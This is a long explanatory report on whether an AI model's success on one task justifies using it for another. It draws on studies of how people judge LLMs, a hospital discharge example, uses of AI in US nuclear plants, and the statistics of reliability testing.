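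The LLMs tested date from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026, which would need harder questions because current models answer most of the old ones correctly. The calculus example is still logically valid, and Vafa and colleagues prove that for almost any pair of models like A and B, some choice of questions would reverse their ranking. It is unknown how often users make such a choice. The scores better support the more modest conclusion that people were about as poor at anticipating GPT-4's errors as those of much weaker models.

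In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that when respondents were confident that a person or an LLM would answer correctly, they were right more often about the person.

### Human difficulty is a poor guide

One explanation is that people judge a model by what people find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and those they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

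A success on one of the hardest problems is also estimated to have raised participants' confidence about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. This inference makes sense for people, since a weak student rarely solves a hard problem, but it misleads when a model's errors follow a different pattern. The researchers only asked for predictions about hard problems, because confidence on easy ones was already close to 100%, so the experiment does not test how a success on a hard problem affects confidence on an easy task.

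A second experiment comes closer to a decision about deployment. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. Participants made 60 choices with feedback before settling on a policy. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose to use it for everything, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box".

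Using the AI for everything added only about one error per 20 problems overall. But all the extra errors were on the easy problems, where the error rate rose from 22% to 34%. If the easy problems had been routine safety checks and the hard ones research questions, using the AI for everything would have been a bad choice.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes. But people could keep judging models by human standards even after those mistakes disappear. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model gives human-like answers, even researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks, as a person's would.

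People also misjudge what a model will choose, which matters for tasks with no single right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they had. People with more experience of AI were no better at predicting its choices.

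Such a misjudgement can leave people worse off when the AI improves, as a simplified version of the researchers' model shows. Suppose a manager loses 1 unit, in effort and error, if she makes a decision herself, and 5 if she delegates it to an AI, because its choices differ from hers. The loss from delegating is proportional to the square of that difference. She expects only half the difference, so she thinks she would lose 1.25 by delegating and makes the decision herself. If the AI improves until she would lose 3 by delegating, she expects to lose 0.75, so she delegates and loses 3 instead of 1.

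### Does one success make a model look good at everything?

People seem to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how another person or an AI had scored. The researchers matched the AIs and the people for accuracy on each topic, but participants expected an AI's scores on different topics to be more closely related than a person's, even after they had seen its results.

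Participants made the same assumption when the AI did worse than they expected. They lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two on which they had been underestimating it. They learned that it was better at some topics than others, but not by how much. The models were weak by current standards, and trivia topics are more alike than letter-writing and dose calculation are.

Just seeing that a system has several functions may have less effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw it produce only a summary, while others saw a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. The second group rated it as more versatile, but their ratings of its intelligence and their trust in its ability, honesty and good intentions were not reliably higher. Participants saw the assistant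 once, briefly, and could not test its answers, so the experiment doesn't show how months of good experience would affect these judgments.

People can also adjust their trust to the task. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday jobs. When the agent emailed a professor, trust was lowest, at 3.1 out of 5, and demand for approval before it acted was highest, at 4.65. An email is visible to someone else and can't be recalled. The students were less wary when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the study rated that job as higher-stakes. They could verify the agent's choice, which is a good reason to worry less if they do verify it. With 20 students and mock documents this is only a hint, but it suggests that people notice when an action is irreversible more readily than when a routine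 check has serious consequences.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that university students' trust in ChatGPT varied from task to task, but those who trusted it more on demanding or factual tasks also tended to trust it more overall.

### People also give up on good systems

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the alternative. Reviewing earlier work, Biswas and colleagues describe how a few visible errors can reduce trust more than the evidence justifies. They also describe a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, BERT likewise predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question with an average probability of 46%, compared with 32% for a right answer.

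In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, parents were less likely to choose a chatbot after seeing it make strange mistakes than after seeing it make understandable ones. The chatbot, Dewey, gives parenting advice, and most of its answers were good. About 900 current or expectant parents saw real conversations in which it had answered the wrong question. Some saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where in the car to fit a car seat when a parent had asked which one to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as an answer about baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Offered a link to the chatbot or a link to articles, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and about 6 in the second went on to use it.

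This is a real objection to the idea that trust keeps growing. A hospital could reject a model that catches dangerous drug interactions because the model once wrote a bizarre line in a newsletter. But aversion protects people only from errors they can see. A parent can tell at once that an answer about baby food is useless, but may miss a misplaced decimal point in a dose because the dose looks like any other. So the same person may reject a model over a silly, harmless mistake and yet accept its plausible errors on a form.

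### Compare the new task with the familiar one

Before citing a model's record on one job as a reason to use it for another, an organisation should write down how the jobs differ in their inputs, the types of error that can occur, the feedback people get and the consequences of a mistake. The table compares two such jobs for a hospital that has used a model to summarise consultations and now wants it to list patients' medicines at discharge.

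| Compare | Familiar task: consultation summary | New task: medicines at discharge | What happens to the earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A recorded conversation | Drug charts, abbreviations, children's doses | Void for kinds of input the old task did not include |
| Error types | A clumsy phrase or a missing detail | A wrong unit or a missing drug | Void for errors the old task could not produce, or that nobody looked for |
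| Feedback | The doctor reads it the same day and remembers the conversation | The patient has left, and harm may look like illness | The old detection rate is void |
| Consequence | Usually a correction at the next visit | Possibly an overdose | The error rate stands, but may now be too high |

Small changes to an input can affect how well a model performs. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), LLMs did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, unlike the human participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which reviews the use of LLMs in psychology, describes their results as surprisingly sensitive to wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further and argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting ability on a benchmark to extend to different inputs. Models often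 cope with inputs nobody has tested, so that is too strong as practical advice. Stronger models may also be more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), predictions of a model's choices became less accurate in a new domain mainly for weaker models. But a model can be consistently wrong, so it still needs to be tested on each new kind of input.

Part of the old record may still be usable. If 40 of the hospital's 2,000 summaries included a child's dose, and someone checked those doses against the chart, the hospital has 40 relevant cases. The other 1,960 provide almost no evidence about children's doses.

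A record of success covers only the errors that someone would have noticed. Doctors who checked whether summaries were clear and complete may never have checked whether a dose was given in milligrams when it should have been in micrograms. The hospital should list the ways the new output could cause harm and ask whether the old checks would have caught each one. Even a long record provides no evidence about errors those checks would have missed.

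Poor feedback on the old task is worse than poor feedback on the new one, because a lack of complaints doesn't give the hospital a success rate to carry over. If feedback was good on the old task but is poor on the new one, the old error rate can still serve as a starting estimate where inputs and error types match. But the hospital can't assume that its reviewers will catch as many errors as before, or that it will notice if the model gets worse.

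Higher stakes raise the accuracy a model needs, but on their own they don't make its past results irrelevant. Two thousand good summaries may justify using the model for more summaries, but they can't show that it makes fewer than one error in a million. Critical tasks also tend to differ in other ways, such as involving emergencies, unusual patients and tired staff, and these differences belong in the comparison too.

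The comparison assumes that the model stays the same. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that results may not carry over between models or versions, so an updated model needs a new test even when the task has not changed.

When different inputs or error types mean that success on one task is not evidence of reliability on another, that success may justify a trial of the new task, with every output checked, but not reliance on the model for that task. Failures on the old task can help in planning the trial. If the summaries sometimes turned "do not take" into "take", the hospital should test for the same mistake in the medicine lists, even if the model has not made it for months, because the new charts may bring it back.

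## Sort uses by what an error can cause: the example of nuclear plants

Before the hospital starts its trial, it should work out who would catch an error in a medicine list, and when. A pharmacist might catch it before the patient leaves. If she doesn't, the family doctor may not see the list for a week, while the patient takes the wrong dose. The harm depends on that path as well as on the mistake. Because the same wrong number can be trivial in one use and deadly in another, an organisation should classify the uses of a model rather than the model itself.

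The nuclear industry already sorts its equipment by what a failure can cause. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks what can go wrong at a plant, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Plant staff can ask the same questions about a sentence from a language model.

### How to trace an error

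An assessor can start with one specific wrong output that the model could plausibly produce, and trace it until it does harm or something stops it. The first step is to find out who or what would act on it. An expert with the source open is in a much better position to catch the error than a colleague who sees only the result, and a machine will carry it out without checking. The next step is to list the barriers, such as a reviewer, a test or an alarm, and check whether each would detect this particular error. The last step is to estimate how long the error could stay hidden, because people may build on it in the meantime.

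Suppose a share q of outputs is wrong, and two checks in a row catch shares d₁ and d₂ of the errors that reach them. The share of outputs that end in harm is

q × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂).

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a colleague catches 90% of the errors, and a later test catches 80% of the rest, then one output in 5,000 does harm. The test can catch what the colleague missed only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If it finds only errors that the colleague would have found anyway, it adds nothing, and one output in 1,000 does harm.

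To see how much the path matters, suppose a reactor's coolant must never exceed 350°C and normally stays between 290°C and 320°C. A model gives the 350°C limit as the top of the normal range. The table shows what this mistake could lead to in five uses that give the model increasing authority. The temperatures are invented, but one of the tools described below has had trouble distinguishing limits from normal ranges.

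| Use | What the error leads to | Who acts on it | What could stop it | How long it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | An engineer works with the wrong range | The engineer | Opening the cited document, or a colleague's review | Minutes to months |
| Sorting defect reports | A report of coolant at 335°C joins the routine queue | Whoever works through that queue | A person who screens reports, or an audit | Days to months |
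| Drafting licence documents | The plant's safety documents give the wrong range | Designers, procedure writers and trainers | Expert review, then the regulator's review | Years |
| Advising operators | An operator hears that 335°C is normal | The operator | Training, written procedures and alarms | Minutes |
| Controlling the plant | Coolant rises towards 350°C | The control system itself | Alarms, an operator who steps in, or separate shutdown equipment | Seconds to minutes |

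Uses lower in the table give the model more authority, but their errors don't necessarily stay hidden longer. A trained operator sees bad advice within minutes, while an error in a licence document may go unquestioned for years. Engineers may even use the erroneous line to set the alarms that are supposed to protect the plant from bad advice. A use therefore shouldn't be put in the lowest class just because it only involves paperwork.

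An organisation should classify each use by the worst outcome an error could realistically cause, counting only barriers that already exist and don't rely on the same model. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, an article by ScottMadden, a consultancy that advises plant owners, also recommends matching controls to the consequences of an error. It adds that a document-search assistant shouldn't need the same controls as software that influences an engineering decision. That is sensible, but engineers search for documents in order to make engineering decisions, so the plant has to know which searches feed into which decisions before it relaxes the controls.

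### Searching documents

US operators currently keep LLMs away from plant controls and use AI for records, schedules, inspections and paperwork. ScottMadden tracks more than 60 deployments at more than ten US operators. About 60% are in active use without any measured operating benefit, though engineers and managers report time savings. According to ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese-language summary, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had been able to adopt AI that year and most had.

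The most widely available of these tools is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Its developer, the start-up Atomic Canyon, and three industry bodies opened it to the whole US fleet on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. One part answers plain-language questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. Another finds "operating experience", the records of what has happened at other plants. The search models learned the field's vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

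NIVA's answers include citations, so an engineer who opens one can catch a wrong temperature in a minute. Citations help much less with omissions. If three plants have reported that a valve sticks and NIVA finds two of the reports, both citations will be correct and the engineer will still underestimate the problem. She could find the third report only by searching another way. People missed documents with keyword searches too, so the fair test is whether NIVA misses more or fewer important documents than they did.

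Nuclear Engineering International reports that work at California's Diablo Canyon plant, where Atomic Canyon installed an earlier tool, proved that the company's models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. The magazine gives no error rate. In September 2025, ten months after Atomic Canyon announced that installation, the company and Idaho National Laboratory were still preparing a standard set of tests for such tools, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Austin (2026) was more careful in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to an NRC symposium, and marked every screenshot as unverified output.

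NIVA's place in the table is about to change. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described the tool at Diablo Canyon as only helping workers navigate documents, "for now". Austin lists a troubleshooting module that would help plan the response when a component degrades, and Atomic Canyon was aiming to start a pilot by the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the module will suggest what may have failed and guide plant operators through complex questions step by step, again with citations that engineers can check before acting.

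That is advice, even though it comes from a search tool. A citation can prove that a pump's manual lists a worn seal as one cause of vibration, but this pump may be vibrating because its shaft is cracked, and an engineer who replaces only the seal would leave that shaft in service. After months of good searches, she may also be inclined to trust the tool's advice, because people extend trust most readily to tasks that look similar. The plant should trace what an error in the troubleshooting module can cause, as it would for any new use, even though the module shares a name with the old one.

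### Sorting defect reports

Workers at nuclear plants file a condition report when they find something wrong, whether it is a broken office chair or a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours going through these reports to decide how serious each one is and who should deal with it, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Software from Nuclearn now does part of this work for roughly half of the US fleet.

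The best-known figures are an investor's claims, from SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*. In one case the software processed 87% of more than 38,000 reports automatically, with a claimed accuracy of 99.95%, and saved over 5,600 hours of engineers' time, or about ten minutes for each report it processed. ScottMadden doesn't class this kind of sorting as a use of LLMs. It classes it as task-specific machine learning, which learns from past records to do one job, but the way to trace an error is the same for both.

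The software handled about 33,000 reports. It would have misrouted about 330 of them at a 1% error rate, and about 17 at the claimed accuracy.

Most misrouted reports would do no harm. A mistake with a report about an office chair, for example, would at worst delay the replacement. The few serious reports are the dangerous ones to misroute, and an overall accuracy figure is a very poor guide to how the software handles them. Suppose one report in 100 matters for safety. A program that marked every report as routine would be 99% accurate and would miss all 330 serious ones. Software that was 99.95% accurate would make only 17 errors, but all 17 could be serious reports, in which case it would miss one in twenty of them. Plant staff therefore need to know what share of the serious reports the software passes as routine.

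Whether anyone catches a misrouted report depends on how the plant organises the work. Traditionally a committee screens the reports, so people check the software's suggestion. ScottMadden suggests that plants ask whether every report still needs to reach the committee, or whether the software could do the routine screening and pass on the exceptions. This would save far more time, but it would also let one mistake defeat two barriers, because the software would determine both how serious a report is and whether a person looks at it. If it classified a leak as routine, the report would not reach the committee.

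Undiscovered errors also accumulate. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* bases its estimate of the time saved on about 40 reports a day, half screened automatically. If 1% of those 20 were misrouted, a plant would gain one misrouted report every five days. With an audit every three months, about 18 could go unnoticed until the next audit.

Nuclearn argues, fairly, that backlogs are themselves a risk. A leak report does no good while it sits unread, and the software's handling of it should be compared with what tired staff would have done. A plant can get most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger if people continue to screen any report that names safety equipment, with those reports picked out by a fixed list of equipment numbers rather than by the software. The software can screen the rest, such as reports about chairs.

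### Drafting licence documents

A company that wants to build a reactor in the US has to send the NRC an application that includes a long safety analysis. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian, made by the start-up Everstar, had produced 208 pages of such an application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks.

Gordian began with documents that experts had already written, mainly a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor. That analysis followed the Energy Department's rules, and Gordian had to turn it into a chapter that followed the NRC's. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how the tool looks up passages in the source documents and writes text that cites them, following instructions that experts prepared for each step. The instructions set out what each section must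 contain, require citations and make the tool check its own work.

An expert then reviewed the chapter. The department's announcement praises the chapter's quality, rigour and depth. A week later, a department spokesperson was more reserved, telling Nuclear News that the expert had found it consistent with a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first draft. The spokesperson also said that Gordian needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range.

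The effect of the mistake in the table depends on its direction. If the tool records the normal maximum of 320°C as the absolute limit, the plant will have to stop for no good reason, and its engineers will soon complain. Recording 350°C as normal is more dangerous because it inconveniences nobody and so is harder to notice. Procedure writers copy the figure and trainers teach it, so the plant's documents lose the safety margin long before the coolant gets that hot.

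A rule that every statement needs a citation would not catch the mistake either, because the source does contain the figure 350°C. The mistake is about what the figure means, and a reviewer has to know the reactor well enough to see it.

The test involved one chapter, made from openly available documents, and neither account reports how many errors the expert found or how long the review took. The test is good evidence that the tool can produce a usable first draft very fast, but it provides hardly any evidence about the errors that survive review, which are the errors that matter here.

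Some tasks look even more clerical and still feed into a safety analysis. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory plan to have an LLM move data between established computer models of how heat travels through nuclear fuel. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that the LLM won't invent new physics or make decisions on its own. But it could pass along a number in the wrong units, and the result would look like the work of software that engineers have trusted for years. Her team expects the AI to both catch and make common errors, so the team will need to find out which the AI does more often.

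### Advising operators

No US plant is known to let an LLM advise its control-room operators, but Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this arrangement, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a test loop at Texas A&M University that imitates how a reactor moves heat. Electric heaters replace the nuclear fuel, a motor moves a dummy control rod, and the loop produces at most 15.7 kilowatts, about as much as a few domestic ovens.

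A "digital twin", a fast computer simulation of the loop, forecast how the loop would respond to a demand for more power. GPT-4o received the current sensor readings, the twin's forecast and a description of the loop that included its temperature limits. In the exchange the paper prints, the loop was idle, and a user asked GPT-4o to assess the loop's state, forecast the effect of a rise in demand and point out any risks.

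The answer was sensible in outline. GPT-4o advised moving the rod from fully inserted to about 66%, which would bring the heating power to about 5.33 kilowatts. It warned the user to make the change gradually and to keep the heaters below 200°C and the coolant below 80°C.

The 5.33 kilowatts came from the twin, however, and the correct value was 5.00. GPT-4o had no other source and no tools for checking the forecast, so it repeated a number that was 6.6% too high. The twin also predicted an electrical output of 1.10 kilowatts when the correct value was 1.89, but GPT-4o did not receive that figure. An operator who looked at the simulation and then asked GPT-4o for a second opinion would have got the same forecast again, reworded. In the formula, d₂ would be close to zero for the twin's errors.

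GPT-4o also seems to have misread what the forecast was for. The twin had predicted how the loop would behave after the rise in demand. GPT-4o compared the idle loop with that prediction and reported the differences as shortfalls. It said that the heaters, which were switched off and at room temperature, were "not operating at the required power level". In a real control room, advice like this could send somebody to look for a fault that didn't exist.

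Lim and colleagues judge the result more favourably. They credit GPT-4o with detailed guidance, including moving the rod in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, but the printed answer contains nothing that specific. They also report that it correctly flagged faulty data they gave it, such as negative flow rates. They give no error rates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably avoid the confusion about the idle loop. A better model would still have repeated the twin's figure of 5.33 kilowatts unless it had an independent way to check it.

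An operator can protect a plant from a model's bad advice if they would have known what to do without it. Tracing what an error can cause therefore has to include the operator's situation. An experienced operator with ten minutes and a written procedure is a strong barrier. The same operator is a much weaker one at four in the morning, with several alarms sounding and a model whose advice has been right all year. Operators would also most want advice under those conditions.

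### Control

The diagram of the test loop shows a dashed line for commands from GPT-4o back to the equipment, but the model had no tools and could only write text. Connecting it would take only a small software change, but would greatly change what an error could cause, because no person would stand between a wrong output and the action. The loop's control system works in steps of a tenth of a second. Nobody can approve ten actions a second, so human oversight at that speed has to mean something other than approving each one.

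Idaho National Laboratory is planning to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The project, called Prometheus, also involves the chip maker Nvidia, according to POWER (2026). Part of it is about design rather than operation. *AI helping build better nuclear reactors* reports that the reactor developer Oklo joined in May 2026 to speed up work on reactors and fuel.

A reactor can be autonomous without a language model running it. In the Texas loop, a small neural network trained on the loop's own measurements predicted the control settings, and GPT-4o only commented on them. Engineers can test a narrow program like this network over the full range of conditions it will meet much more easily than they can test a general-purpose model. "AI control" can refer to either kind of program, so a reader first needs to know which one is meant.

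In September 2025, De Chant (2025) wrote in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* that no one was proposing to let an AI run a reactor. But that December, Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, presented a slide predicting less than 5% human intervention during normal operations, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He was speaking at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna. Khlaaf told 404 Media that this showed a concerted effort to move away from keeping humans in the loop. Guerra, who was in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people could lose the knowledge and safety culture they need to respond.

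The 5% figure is less informative than it sounds. If it counts routine adjustments, a plant could automate nearly all of them without adding much danger. The figure also leaves out abnormal operations, where accidents begin. Guerra's second worry seems more serious. An operator who hardly ever touches the controls on a normal day will have had little practice when something goes wrong, and the operator is one of the last remaining barriers in the table.

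People in the nuclear industry disagree about AI's future role in plants. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects AI to stay out of decisions about plant operations in the short and long term, according to ITHome's summary. He sells a search tool to cautious customers and so has reason to say this, just as the Energy Department has reason to sound ambitious. A plant should classify its current uses the same way whichever forecast is right.

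### Is licensing paperwork or safety work?

People disagree most sharply about licence documents, because they disagree about what the documents are for. Microsoft, which worked on the Gordian test, has called licensing the biggest single bottleneck for new nuclear projects. If the work is mainly putting known facts into the required format, a tool that does it in a day is clearly useful.

Guerra, a nuclear safety engineer, and Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, argue that this misunderstands the process. They say licensing exists to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Engineers reach that understanding by working through the hazards and comparing designs, and the document records what they have learned. In Britain, the document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated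 use and setting. If a model writes the argument, the people responsible for the plant may have the document without understanding the risks.

They don't think review solves the problem. A reviewer would face fluent, correct-looking text with a few subtle errors, and automation bias would incline her to accept it. They argue that reviewing carefully enough to overcome this bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

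If a team of four took five weeks to write the 208 pages, they spent about 800 working hours, or nearly four hours a page. Human drafts need review as well, so AI would lose its advantage only if its draft took almost four more hours per page to check than a human one. That is hard to believe for a page that describes the site, but quite possible for a page on what happens when the cooling fails, where the reviewer may have to redo the calculation.

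Some of the evidence in *Fission for Algorithms* is weak for this purpose. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, but those models are old, and Gordian works from documents it can look up. They also cite the METR trial in which AI slowed down experienced programmers, but it involved early-2025 tools and a different job. A more relevant NASA review from March 2025 found no study that had measured the cost of producing safety arguments with and without LLMs, or how automation affects the people who supervise it. This supports Guerra and Khlaaf's claim that the promised savings are unsubstantiated, but not their stronger claim that the savings are impossible.

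The developers' main reply is that people check everything. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Nelli Babayan said the drafts are there for humans to refine section by section. The Energy Department's formula is that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI every day, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets the work 70% to 90% of the way and that the expert remains responsible for examining it. He added that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures themselves.

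Harter's last point is good if managers leave the time in the schedule. But the promise of review addresses the concern that drafts contain errors, not the concern that reviewers will understand less. It also depends on the reviewers being experts. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that in one of Microsoft's demonstrations, the user asked the model to explain a picture from a nuclear plant's application, which nobody qualified to work on such an application should need to do.

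The argument about understanding applies less to the Gordian test than to what may follow it. In the test, experts had already done the safety analysis and learned from it before the tool rewrote it for a different regulator. But the Energy Department foresees eventually using the same system to produce preliminary safety analyses, the kind of document that Gordian started from. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection would then apply in full, because it might be that nobody had worked through the hazards first. A company could reasonably accept AI for the conversion and refuse it for the original analysis.

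The department also replies that the tool exposes gaps. Gordian flagged information that was missing from its sources or inconsistent between them, and the spokesperson told Nuclear News that such problems might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. Errors are much less dangerous when engineers write the analysis and the tool only searches it for contradictions. A false alarm wastes some time, and a missed contradiction leaves the document no worse than it was. The engineers also still understand the analysis. TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, uses AI partly in this way, to check its plans and designs. The benefit lasts only as long as the engineers keep checking as carefully as they did before they had the tool.

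The NRC is the last check on a flawed document before it takes effect, and its staff have begun to use AI too. Nicholas Buggs, of the NRC's information office, says experts validate the outputs every time, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The Energy Department wants a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing, and its team plans an AI reviewer that would compare drafts with NRC guidance before submission.

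These checks may not all be independent. If Gordian's successor mistakes an operating range for a safety limit, an AI reviewer built on a similar model may well make the same mistake, and so may a regulator's AI assistant. Three reviews that each catch 90% of errors would let through one error in 1,000 if they were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same ones. At least one reviewer should therefore work from the original analysis without seeing any model's interpretation of it.

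## Set a reliability target and work out how much testing it needs

Once the hospital has traced the harm a wrong medicine list can cause, it can decide how often it will accept a seriously wrong list reaching a patient. Suppose it discharges 20,000 patients a year and would tolerate one such list every five years, or one in 100,000. If pharmacists catch 90% of the model's serious errors before patients leave, the model may make one serious error in every 10,000 lists. If they catch only half, it may make one in every 50,000. The model's target therefore depends on the pharmacists' detection rate, which somebody has to measure, for example by planting errors.

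The error rate of the people who do the job now also matters. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that human surgery fails fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. If the hospital's doctors get one list in 500 seriously wrong, a model that does so once in 1,000 would be an improvement even though both miss the target, provided pharmacists check its lists as well as they check the doctors'.

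### The bands engineers use

The right measure of reliability depends on the job. A control system acts all the time, so it needs a limit on failures per hour. A protection system is separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state whatever the controller does. It acts only when something has gone wrong, so its measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. For a model that drafts documents, the natural measure is errors per document, and the arithmetic is the same as for failures on demand.

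IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics, divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the range for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
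| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose a reactor needs its shutdown system about once a year, and its owner will accept at most one failed shutdown in 10,000 years. The system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, which is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that there is no SIL 0. Even a safety function at the lowest level, SIL 1, therefore has to work at least nine times in ten.

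The bands are useful for setting a target, but a developer can't earn a SIL for a language model by following good practice. The probabilities apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware. For software, the standard recommends stricter development practices at higher levels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still couldn't agree on how reliable those practices make a system.

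### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a share p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a system this bad would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

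n ≈ 3/p.

The table also shows how long a pharmacist would need to score the results at ten minutes a list.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time to score them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 300 working years |

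For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The confidence level describes how rarely a bad system would pass the test. It is not the chance that a system that passed is good, which also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the test.

To have a decent chance of passing, a model has to be much better than its target. If the target is one failure in 100 trials and the model's true rate is one in 200, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its true rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 74%. The hospital can allow for bad luck by accepting one failure in about 470 trials, or two in about 630, with the same 95% confidence, but it has to choose which rule to use before the test starts. A developer who tries 14 different prompts, each with a true rate of one failure in 100 trials, has about an even chance that at least one will pass the 300-trial test.

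### Where language models break the assumptions

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, correctly scored, and drawn from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations that will arise in use and how often each occurs. The system must also stay the same. Tests of conventional software can also fail to meet these conditions, but all of them are harder to meet with language models.

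A random test can miss rare situations. If one discharge in 1,000 involves a particular drug combination, 300 randomly chosen lists have a 74% chance of containing no such case. The model could get the list wrong for every patient on that combination and still pass. The profile can also shift after the test, for example if staff start using the model for more difficult patients. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no known way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

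The profile has to include how people phrase their requests. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) asked an assistant at Idaho National Laboratory, based on GPT-4o, for the stiffness of an alloy used in nuclear plants. Three wordings of the question produced answers of 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all acceptable for room temperature, so the wording had little effect. But none of the questions gave a temperature, and none of the answers pointed this out, although the alloy loses about 40% of its stiffness at 2,000°F. Rewording a question can therefore reveal an unstable answer but may not reveal an omission that every answer shares. This example doesn't show how common the problem is, because the model is old and the three questions were asked in one conversation.

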